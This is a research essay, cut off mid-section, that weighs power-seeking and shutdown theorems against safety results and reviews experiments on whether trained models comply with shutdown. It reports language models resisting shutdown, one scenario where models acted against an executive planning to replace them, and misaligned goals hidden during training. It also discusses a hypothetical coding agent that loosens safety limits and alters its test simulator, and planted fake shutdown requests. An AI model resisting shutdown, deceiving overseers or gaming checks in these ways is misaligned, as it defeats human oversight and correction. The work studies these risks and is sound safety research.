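An agent acts on the values it has, so we cannot predict what it will do by counting rearranged values. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, considers whether the count might instead measure how easily the agent could have turned out differently. But this would require showing that slightly different designers or training environments would have produced the rearranged values.

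In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make robbery mildly good and helping terrible, but Thorstad could not easily have ended up with those values. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of ways to assign the values in which helping is not best from one half to three quarters, but it does little to make Thorstad more likely to commit a crime.

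A defender of the theorems can reply that the number of bad options does matter if each one is a separate opportunity for error. Suppose there are 200 harmful outcomes, and training has a 1% chance of mistakenly ranking each one above shutdown. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 87%. But in the old-lady case the mistakes would not be independent, because someone who understands what is wrong with robbing her will probably also understand what is wrong with blackmailing her.

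So the objection is strong if trained systems learn general values that cover many outcomes at once, and weaker if they learn a patchwork of values that can go wrong in many places. The theorems do not show which of these they learn, and the answer also determines what an agent would do in Thorstad's Dreamland.

Carlsmith gives another reply, which doesn't rely on counting, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He argues that because power is useful for pursuing objectives, AI systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives will by default have incentives to seek it. This avoids Thorstad's objection to rearranged goals, but it assumes that the systems' objectives are problematic. Carlsmith also concedes that developers who actively try may not find it very hard to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways.

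### How much does training carry over?

Thorstad also argues that training constrains what an agent will do in new situations. Thorstad is replying to informal predictions that AI systems will be dangerously misaligned, but if the argument is right, it also counts against Krakovna and Kramár's assumption of a random draw. Thorstad grants that agents sometimes learn the wrong goal. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves, and it ignored the chests to collect keys when keys were plentiful. But that agent was very simple, and Thorstad argues that such mistakes become less likely, and less varied, as systems grow more capable and train in a broader range of environments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that its only aim was curing cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up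 the research and gave sensible moral reasons.

CoinRun partly supports this argument. The agent learned an unintended goal, but it was simple and closely related to the intended one. A random sample of all goals compatible with its training would include many stranger ones, with arbitrary rewards for states the agent had never seen.

GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence, because a system can know what people want to hear without being motivated by it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how a system with misaligned goals could behave well as long as it expected people to penalize bad behavior. It would earn high rewards in training, which would reinforce its misaligned goals, and it would seek power more directly once it detected that training was over. Such a system could give the same answer about the tumors. Its goals and the ones its developers intended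 would both be training-compatible, so good behavior in training would not show which it had.

This argument is a serious reply to the claim that broad training is enough. But it does not support the assumption of a random draw, because it gives a specific reason why training might favor certain misaligned goals. Anyone who accepts the argument has less need of Krakovna and Kramár's count.

### Which biases survive weak assumptions?

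Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume very little about the people who design AI systems. He cites Dmitri Gallow's result that such weak assumptions imply only a few instrumental biases: agents tend to preserve their options, preserve their current goals and leave less of the future to chance. These biases do not include a general tendency to seek power over people.

A bias toward preserving options also does not lead directly to disempowering humanity. Gallow argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. A bias toward keeping options open is different from a bias toward maximizing the chance that they stay open. Thorstad adds that power in Turner and colleagues' sense can be harmless. For example, an agent that wants to save the whales gains power in this sense when it becomes better able to save them.

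These points are a strong objection to using the theorems to predict a catastrophe, which is Thorstad's main target, but a weaker objection to using them to predict that agents will resist shutdown. Two of Gallow's surviving biases work against corrigibility, because an agent that tends to preserve its options has some reason to avoid shutdown, and one that tends to preserve its goals has some reason to resist correction. However, these biases may be slight, and the value an agent places on obeying its operators could easily outweigh a slight bias.

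*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues, in reply to Thorstad, that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for many different goals, but accepts that the idea may be of limited help in predicting what AI agents will do. It adds that the idea predicts their behavior more reliably if they have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The paper does not defend the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically dangerous.

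### Turner's change of view

Turner now considers the study of optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment, and has called it a serious error not to have accepted that criticism earlier. Part of the reason is that the agent in the 2021 theorem pursues reward, while a trained system may not pursue it at all. Reward in training strengthens whatever produced the behavior that earned it.

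Suppose a delivery agent could earn more reward in the long run by disabling its off switch, but never tries this during training. The optimal policy includes disabling the switch, but no reward reinforces it. The agent might still disable the switch later if it had learned to plan ahead in pursuit of some internal goal. Turner thinks we can learn something interesting about such agents from the theorems, and that the 2022 version is more likely to apply to realistic systems than the original.

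The proofs are still valid, but this matters for the second premise of the symmetry argument, which compares how well the assumptions of safety and failure results fit real systems. Turner's criticism gives us a reason to think that the assumptions of the 2021 theorem fit them poorly. The off-switch game has a similar weakness, because it also assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, which training may not produce.

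### A proof that catastrophic proxies exist

Some failure results make no claim about most goals. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that a proxy can match human values very closely and still be catastrophic to maximize. In its model, developers check that an agent's value function, the proxy, is close enough to the human one, then deploy the agent, which optimizes the world with ever greater power. A proxy is catastrophic if this optimization always drives the expected human value toward its lowest possible level.

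Their first example is a railroad junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching.

| Outcome | Human value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The proxy is right about three of the four outcomes, but an agent that maximizes it causes a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if humans consider no outcome perfect (worth 1) and do not value all outcomes equally, the check can exclude every catastrophic proxy only if it allows no errors. If humans do consider some outcomes perfect, the check can usually allow a few errors and still exclude every catastrophic proxy, because such a proxy must also be wrong about every perfect outcome.

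In a world that varies continuously, no check that allows even a tiny error rate is strict enough. The proof starts with the human value function and, roughly speaking, adds a spike that raises the value of the worst possible state to 1. A thin enough spike will pass the check, however low the permitted error rate.

A third theorem covers agents that value everything humans value but make different trade-offs. For instance, a restaurant agent might value customer satisfaction and the number of meals served, yet give up all customer satisfaction to serve more meals. How bad the result can be depends on which combinations of the things the agent values are physically possible.

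These theorems refute the claim that a proxy is safe to maximize if it is accurate enough. But Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They describe the spiked proxy as "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict check to be well aligned.

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires an assumption about which errors training tends to produce. Suppose the railroad proxy has exactly one error, which is equally likely to affect any of the four outcomes, and the wrong value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent then causes a crash only if the error affects the crash outcome and raises its value above 0.9. The probability of that is 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%.

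In a larger world, catastrophic proxies are less likely under this assumption about errors, but harder to rule out. With 20 switches there would be over a million outcomes. If only one were the worst, and the best were still worth 0.9, the probability of a catastrophic proxy would fall to about one in ten million. But to exclude every such proxy, developers would need an error rate below one in a million instead of below one in four.

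Other assumptions would give different numbers. Cross and colleagues suggest modeling training as a process that favors simple value functions, but point out that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. They would need a further assumption about training to get a definite probability.

This makes the fragility theorems a closer counterpart to the existence proofs of safe behavior than the power-seeking theorems are. The off-switch game shows that an agent can defer, and the fragility theorems show that a nearly accurate proxy can be catastrophic. Neither shows that training will produce such an agent or proxy. If that gap is a reason not to expect deferring agents, it is equally a reason not to expect spiked proxies.

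Cross and colleagues see their work as a reason to limit how hard AI systems optimize, and suggest quantilizers as one way to do so. A thin spike attracts an agent that maximizes without limit, but a quantilizer rarely chooses it. If the base distribution gives the spike a probability of one in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most one time in ten million, however high the spike's score.

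## Can one model yield both a failure theorem and a safety theorem?

One model can yield both a failure theorem and a safety theorem, and such pairs are the cleanest test of the symmetry argument. The two theorems share most of their idealizations, so a critic who rejects the model as unrealistic must reject both. Any reason to give one more weight must come from the few assumptions they don't share or from how much each one claims.

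### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers designers who give an agent a fixed objective before it knows anything about its environment. The designers' true preferences assign every outcome a value between −1 and 1 but are too complex to write down, so they give the agent a proxy. The proxy scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. The agent then learns how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

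Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. Designers could fix either loophole once they noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many loopholes to list in advance.

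The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines, each involving an untrained neural network. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network would be much worse, because it would skillfully rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary objective. A catastrophe is an average result below a safety threshold T, which lies between these baselines. The term therefore covers any agent that does sufficiently worse than one that knows nothing, even if it doesn't cause human extinction.

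The failure theorem gives a minimum for I, the number of bits of information that the proxy must carry about the true preferences if the average result is to reach T:

I ≥ (1/p) × D(T‖b)

Here p is the attainability of outcomes. It is the chance that a capable agent aiming for one particular outcome can achieve it, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest. The baseline term b is the average true value of maximizing an arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation. D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

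D(T‖b) = T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b))

With T = 0.5 and b = 0.01, this is 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

A special case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and 1% are safe. Raising the chance of picking a safe outcome from 1% to 50% takes 2.33 bits. But the designers don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Marklund and colleagues model this by sorting the outcomes at random into groups, say a million, only one of which the agent will be able to reach. Since it could be any of them, the proxy has to raise the chance to 50% in every group, which takes 2.33 bits per group, or 2.33 million bits in total.

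### Is that a lot?

In this example the answer is no. The proxy needs about 290 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 50,000-word book in plain text. If the designers conveyed their preferences only by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice would supply at most one bit, so they would need at least 2.3 million choices. A large developer could probably collect that many.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. In the grid example, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, and the designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes to cover every contingency. However, D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe one. With a threshold of 0.5, D reaches a terabyte only if b is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. b could be that small if nearly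 all the outcomes counted are meaningless strings of data. But then one general fact, that people don't want meaningless data, would rule out nearly all of them.

The theorem assumes that the true value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so it excludes general facts about which outcomes are good or bad. An agent that learned that a blackout in one city is bad would learn nothing about a blackout in the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which the outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. In this version, p is the chance of reaching any outcome in a group.

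How much this helps depends on how attainability varies within a group. Take a deterministic environment and a group of a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million:

- If the outcomes are always attainable or unattainable together, p is still one in a million and the bound stays at 2.33 million bits. Marklund and colleagues use this assumption to argue that generalizing is unlikely to solve the problem.
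- If each outcome is attainable independently of the others, the group as a whole is attainable about 63% of the time. If no group does better, the bound falls to less than 4 bits.

Reality is presumably somewhere in between, but there are many ways to keep a grid running, and it would be strange if circumstances always blocked all of them.

Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. The theorem places almost no restrictions on this objective, the proxy, but its assumptions about the preferences are restrictive. One of them, independence, describes human preferences badly. The theorem also assumes that the designers specify the objective only once. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps learning what people want, partly by asking them, would need less information at the start.

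### The same proxy, optimized gently

The safety theorem in the same paper is called Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that does not fully maximize its proxy. The agent instead chooses a probability distribution P over policies that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy score) − D(P‖P₀)

P₀ is a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and λ sets how hard the agent optimizes. When λ is 0, the agent follows P₀. As λ increases, the agent shifts probability toward policies with high proxy scores. Marklund and colleagues compare this to the common practice of keeping a language model close to its original version during later training.

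According to Goldilocks' Law, for any limit on information, however low, some proxy within the limit and some λ above 0 together give a better average result than the best uninformed policy. The main condition is that policies which look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ in value.

To prove it, Marklund and colleagues use a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus random noise. A small enough η makes the information in the proxy arbitrarily low. As λ rises from 0, the average true value initially rises at η times the average variance in true value among the policies in P₀. This rate is positive, so a small enough λ produces a gain.

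The gain can be tiny. Suppose two policies look equally good, but one will turn out to be worth 0.6 and the other 0.4. Picking at random averages 0.5, with a variance of 0.01. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the agent averages about 0.5001. The theorem guarantees only that the gain is above zero. It also doesn't establish how far developers can raise λ before the gain becomes a loss.

| | Failure theorem | Goldilocks' Law |
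|---|---|---|
| Which proxies it covers | Every proxy with too little information | At least one proxy, however little information it carries |
| How the agent optimizes | Fully | Gently, staying close to uninformed policies |
| Independent rewards | Required, for outcomes or for groups of them | Not required |
| Other main assumptions | True values are independent of what is attainable | Finitely many policies and outcomes; some uninformed policies turn out better than others |
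| Size of the effect | A definite number of bits | Any gain above zero |

If all policies look equally good in advance, the gentle agent becomes the full maximizer as λ increases without limit. One proxy with too few bits can then illustrate both theorems, because optimizing it fully leads to catastrophe while optimizing it gently leads to a small improvement.

The failure theorem is stronger, since it covers every proxy below the limit, but it needs the less realistic assumption. Someone who objects to independent rewards has a reason to discount the failure theorem and keep Goldilocks' Law. However, Goldilocks' Law gives little reason to trust any particular proxy. A proxy with a reversed sign also carries information about human preferences, but optimizing it even gently makes the average result worse. A quantilizer's bound on harm, by contrast, holds for every proxy.

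### Dreamland

The original power-seeking theorem also gives a reassuring result in a different environment. The warehouse robot can be off, sort parcels or patrol the aisles, and being off is best in a third of the ways to assign three rewards to these states. Suppose the designers replace the off state with Thorstad's Dreamland, the network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. Each state in Dreamland might stand for an internal process such as counting sheep.

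With eight dream states there are ten rewards to assign, and the highest falls in Dreamland in 80% of the arrangements. In those arrangements, a patient robot would enter Dreamland and stay there. With 98 dream states the figure is 98%. A sufficiently large Dreamland also satisfies the stricter version of the theorem, which holds at every discount rate, because it contains a relabeled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The proof applies to whichever set of options is larger, whether or not those options are dangerous.

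Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for anyone who uses the theorem as a warning. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy remedy, so the threat is not lasting. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would value the dream states equally, they give up the counting argument behind the original warning.

Turner's *MDPs are not subjective* answers a related objection. The objection is that what looks like one state in a Markov decision process (MDP) might really be a million similar states, so the theorem's prediction depends on how somebody chooses to describe the world. Turner once agreed but now thinks this is wrong, because the agent's design and the dynamics of its task determine the model. This is a good reply to someone who multiplies states only on paper, but it doesn't remove Thorstad's dilemma. Designers who built a Dreamland would be changing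 the task itself, and a correct model would have to include the new states.

Defenders of the theorem could therefore accept that most reward functions favor Dreamland but deny that this makes it a remedy. Suppose the designers assign 10 to sorting, 5 to patrolling and 0 to every dream state. The robot sorts parcels whether there are eight dream states or eight million, because its reward function is not among the majority that favor Dreamland. That is a fair reason to doubt that Dreamland would work, and it is also Thorstad's reason for doubting that the original theorem predicts resistance to shutdown. The symmetry argument is strongest here because both results come from the same theorem and need the same missing premise about training.

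Counting similar states as one outcome also affects both results. If the robot treats the eight dream states as one outcome, Dreamland's share falls from 80% to a third. If it treats a hundred ways of staying on as the single outcome "carry on working", shutdown's share rises from 1 in 101 to one half.

The best reason for treating the two cases differently is that ways of staying on differ in more important respects. Many goals depend on whether a robot sorts parcels, patrols or acquires a second warehouse, but very few depend on whether it counts sheep or goats. This is plausible, but it assumes something about which goals agents will have, and the reshuffling of rewards was supposed to make such an assumption unnecessary. In an earlier and longer paper, Thorstad calls a wider version of this difficulty the "wise fool problem". The theorems are meant to warn about agents clever enough to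 disempower humanity, but they model those agents with a simple form of reinforcement learning.

### A universe made of bits

That paper finds a similar reversal in a model that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. Their universe consists of regions filled with bits. An agent can destroy an intact bit to gain one unit of energy and use one unit to restore a spent bit elsewhere. It values each region's intact bits according to a weight for that region.

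Suppose an intact bit is worth 1 to the agent in the region where humans live and 2 elsewhere. Destroying a bit in the human region to restore one elsewhere gains the agent 2 − 1 = 1, so it strips the human region of intact bits. If an intact bit in the human region is worth 3 instead, the agent strips the other regions to restore bits in the human region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares drew a pessimistic conclusion from the model. Even when the human weight is high, the agent fills much of the human region with intact bits and burns the rest, which is unlikely to be what the inhabitants want. Thorstad replies that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who would have every reason to make the human weight large.

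Both points are reasonable. A high weight prevents the agent from stripping the region for resources, but it helps the inhabitants only if the agent counts something they care about.

### Nayebi's impossible and possible agents

The pair of results in Nayebi's paper concerns the 2015 list of requirements for corrigibility. The failure result covers environments with three features:

- The agent can shut itself down, after which its reward is always 0.
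- It can rewire its reward, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward.
- There are catastrophic states that people would hate but that earn a positive reward.

Under Nayebi's proposition, no agent that maximizes the discounted sum of a single reward can meet all five requirements in every such environment. Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step, the rewired reward is 3 per step and the discount rate γ is 0.9. Honest work can earn at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while rewiring earns 30, so the agent rewires itself and neglects its task. It also declines to shut down whenever it expects to earn more than 0 by continuing.

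A further step in the proof places a valuable resource where the agent can reach it only by passing through a catastrophic state. This step works only if the agent can't rewire its reward, since rewiring would give it twice as much reward as the resource. The proposition also models shutdown as the agent's own choice, but an agent that declines to switch itself off wouldn't necessarily resist a person who presses the button.

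The safety result is about an agent with five objectives, in order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task. Nayebi calls the ordering lexicographic, which normally means a lower objective matters only when the higher ones are tied. In the theorem, however, the agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart to have a similar effect.

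The weights in the following example satisfy Nayebi's conditions if task reward stays between −10 and 10 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5. The table compares the worst result the agent could get by waiting for approval with the best it could get by acting at once.

| Objective | Weight | Worst case if it waits | Best case if it acts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 | 1 | −1 |
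| Access to the off switch | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Low impact | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Task | 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Waiting scores higher even in this comparison, so the agent always waits, regardless of what it or the human knows or how often the human makes mistakes. This guarantee depends on the limit on task reward. It would fail if the task could be worth up to 100, because the totals would then be −1.1 for waiting and 0.6 for acting.

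Always waiting does not guarantee a good result. In Nayebi's example, the agent's action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The agent meets every requirement that applies to a single round and still produces a result worth −2. Nayebi proves that the agent does no harm on average if shutdown does no harm on average and the human refuses whenever the action is expected to be worse than shutdown.

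### Does the safety result survive errors and longer games?

Nayebi extends the theorem to agents that learn their objectives imperfectly. With the weights in the table, an error of 0.001 in the learned objective and another 0.001 in planning allow a failure probability of up to 16%. Designers can lower this bound by widening the gaps between the weights. But the theorem requires the error in the learned objective to be small in every possible history, not just on average. A thin spike like the one in Cross and colleagues' proof would violate that condition while barely changing the average error.

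The extension to many rounds has a more serious limitation, because it works only for very impatient agents. An agent might misbehave now to gain something later, so the proof requires the penalty for misbehaving in one round to outweigh anything the agent could gain in later rounds. Nayebi limits the discount rate γ to 1/3 or lower, depending on the smallest possible impact penalty, but the theorem's conditions can be stricter. The safety margin for low impact is at most the weight on low impact, α₄. The allowance for later rounds is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. That sum is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights must each be larger than α₄, so the margin can exceed the allowance only if γ is below 1/9.

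At that rate, a reward two rounds away counts for about 1% of its value. The main power-seeking results about shutdown concern patient agents, so the two sets of theorems largely cover different agents. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards for more patient agents, but a limit on every reward would also shrink the penalties that the proof relies on.

The failure probability that small errors allow also grows quickly over time. With γ = 0.05, errors that allow a one-in-a-million chance of failure in the first round allow about a 17% chance over five rounds. The agent values later rounds so little that it can behave badly in them and still be close to optimal.

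Nayebi's paper has another pair of results about checking whether an agent is safe. No program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave, because such a program could also decide whether any computer program eventually halts, which is impossible. Nayebi argues that the check becomes feasible if it covers only a limited number of steps. But the proposed test passes any agent whose estimated rate of misbehavior is below one in four, so it would usually pass an agent that misbehaves one time in ten.

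### What changes between the paired results

| Pair | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Marklund and colleagues' two theorems | The environment, the preferences and possibly the proxy | How hard the agent optimizes |
| Avoiding shutdown and entering Dreamland | The theorem and the optimal agent | How many harmless states the agent can retire to |
| Stripping and enriching the human region | The universe and the agent's abilities | The weight on the human region |
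| Nayebi's impossible and possible agents | The agent maximizes a single number | The objective, the chance to rewire it, and the agent's patience |

Nayebi's pair is the least controlled of these comparisons. The corrigible agent avoids the impossibility result partly because waiting earns a large reward and partly because the game doesn't let it rewire that reward, since a single round has no later rewards to replace. Having five objectives instead of one isn't the reason, because their weighted sum is itself a single reward. If a patient version of the agent could swap its weighted sum for a larger constant, the reasoning behind the impossibility result would apply to it too.

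The other three pairs move from failure to safety by changing something designers might control: the amount of optimization, the options available to the agent, or the weight on human interests. A critic therefore can't dismiss only the safety result by calling the model a toy, and has to argue instead that developers will be unable or unwilling to make the change. For example, developers might not be able to tell when λ is too high, or they might raise it anyway because a more capable agent earns more money. None of the theorems settles these claims about engineering and incentives.

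## Do trained systems behave as either set of theorems suggests?

Experiments can show whether a proof's assumptions hold for a trained system. Most of the evidence comes from language models that are ordered to stop. Researchers have also trained agents to be neutral about when they shut down, and studied what happens when training keeps a model close to a trusted starting point.

### Thirteen models and a list of math problems

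In the best-known experiment, which Thorstad summarizes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen leading models to request and solve math problems one at a time. Partway through, each model learned that its next request would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

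An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time after a further instruction to shut down even if this interrupted its task. Telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

The first set of figures resembles what Krakovna and Kramár's theorem predicts for an agent whose goal is drawn at random from those that fit its training. But adding a sentence to a prompt does not retrain a model, so if the models had resisted only because training left them with a goal that ranked shutdown low, the extra sentence should have made little difference. The drop suggests that their behavior depended heavily on how they interpreted their instructions.

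Thornley's theorem fits the original condition better. It concerns an agent that expects to do better by continuing, and Thorstad thinks this may describe models well when nobody has asked them to honor a shutdown. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat disgusting things he finds on walks, but once told to drop one, he prefers to drop it. A request to shut down can similarly change what an agent prefers. The request is evidence that continuing may be harmful, as in the off-switch game, and the agent may also care about obeying it. An agent that cares about obeying violates Thornley's condition that it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. GPT-5 and o3 behaved as if requests mattered to them for one of these reasons, but we can't tell which from the experiment.

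Thorstad also warns against inferring much about catastrophes from this experiment. It covered a single task in which continuing did no harm, and most of the resistance that remained after the extra instructions came from Grok 4. These are fair objections to a prediction of catastrophe, but they are less reassuring about everyday use, because people often give instructions as incomplete as the original ones.

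### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind rebuilt an earlier version of the experiment and ran it on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only paused to save its work. Each row below covers 1,000 trials.

| What the model knew | Immediate compliance |
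|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it and its machine will be wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after it has finished the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 trials each. (A thousand trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.)

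Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to finish their assigned task and that it was unclear to them which instruction took priority. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. In 89% of the failures that occurred despite a warning, that reasoning considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In a comment below the post, one of the researchers compares the model to an escape room player who is told that picking up the next key will end the game early. The player might well think the announcement is another puzzle.

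Another commenter thinks the results show just what the theory of instrumental goals predicts. The model infers that staying on would help it finish its task, and it stays on unless an explicit instruction outweighs that reason. On this view, developers can block one such behavior at a time, but a more capable model will find others that nobody thought to forbid. One of the researchers replied that it matters whether the goal comes from the prompt or the model carries it from task to task. If the goal comes from the prompt, the prompt can also contain a constraint that overrides it. The commenter doubted that this matters much, since a model could work out in every new task that staying on is useful.

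Both readings predict most of the results in the table. Even the last row doesn't separate them, because a model with no tasks left gains nothing by staying on. The row about replacement counts against a strong drive to survive for its own sake, but the instrumental reading doesn't assume such a drive. A better test would give the model a goal through training rather than stating it in the prompt. One of the researchers expected stronger resistance in that case.

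An Anthropic experiment quoted by another commenter comes closer to this test. Most models still acted against a fictional executive who planned to replace them, even though they had no explicit goal and the replacement shared the same priorities. Unclear task instructions cannot easily explain this. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behavior came from a desire to continue, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the scenario.

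### When the agent can check who is asking

A model that ignores an order to stop may doubt that the order is genuine, so in *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave models a way to check. They inserted a shutdown request partway through records of agents at work and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first verify the operator's digital signature. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 records, for a total of 63,000 tests.

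The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and in 3.6% of those based on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% for recordings of real developers working with an AI assistant. These rates are far from what a random draw of goals would produce. However, training presumably included many instructions to stop, while Krakovna and Kramár's theorem requires an unfamiliar situation. The result therefore does not contradict the theorem, but it gives us a reason to doubt that the theorem's conditions hold for ordinary requests.

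Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they planted a fake request in a file or database that the agent was reading. In the planted tests, the agent should ignore the request and keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with check | Ignored a genuine request, without check | Stopped for a planted request, without check |
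|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The off-switch game predicts that an agent will defer less when the signal from the human is less reliable. Consistent with this, removing the check raised non-compliance in 12 of 14 comparisons across the two benchmarks. But the researchers also removed the reminder about verification and the description of a trusted operator, so this is not a clean test of the theorem. The result also doesn't show that the models defer because they are uncertain about what people want, since a model with a rule to obey its operator would comply more often if it could recognize its operator.

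Without the check, the models that best obeyed genuine requests tended to be the easiest to fool, though DeepSeek did fairly well both at obeying genuine requests and at not being fooled.

In the developer recordings, 61% of the failures, or a little under 1% of all tests, came after the model had confirmed the signature. Not all of these were resistance. In almost a fifth of the failures in these recordings, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. In about a quarter, it said the task came first. DeepSeek's failure rate on software repairs rose from 1.6% near the start of a record to 6.1% near the end, where models more often said they were nearly finished. This is roughly what we would expect if a model gives some weight to completing its task, though Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons do not establish a model's motives.

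The tests cover only the most basic of the 2015 requirements for corrigibility, that an agent shuts down on command. They don't show whether a model would act in advance to stop people from giving the command, which is what most of the failure theorems are about.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Some researchers have tried to train a safe disposition, starting from an assumption that the failure theorems share. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) says that the main theorems about shutdown all concern agents with complete preferences. Such an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them, and any improvement to one option breaks the tie. If an agent is indifferent between a short run with three deliveries and a long run with five, it must prefer a long run with six deliveries to the short run, so it has a reason to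 keep itself running.

Thornley proposes agents with gaps in their preferences. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent can prefer six deliveries to five if both trajectories have the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however good one of them is. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Having no preference is defined by behavior, and means that the agent picks at random when it can simply choose between a short trajectory and a long one.

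An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would not be safe. But in realistic cases the agent can only change the chances of an early or late shutdown, and it usually has to give something up to do so. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies Neutrality, which means the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths, for example by blocking its shutdown button.

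| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 10 | 20% | 3.6 |
| Block the button | 1 | 9 | 80% | 7.4 |

An agent that maximizes expected value blocks the button. A neutral agent compares 2 with 1 and 10 with 9, and leaves the button alone. It acts as if it could not affect when it shuts down, but it still has a reason to make an early shutdown go well. A utility-indifferent agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it doesn't prepare for shutdown.

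Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward scheme for training this disposition. It works as follows:

1. The agent collects coins in a small gridworld, where it can press a button to delay its shutdown.
2. It plays the same gridworld many times in a row without remembering its earlier choices.
3. Its reward for a coin shrinks if it has already chosen the same trajectory length often.

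The reward for a coin of value c is

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current round, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of that length, keeps long trajectories from getting more reward just because they contain more coins.

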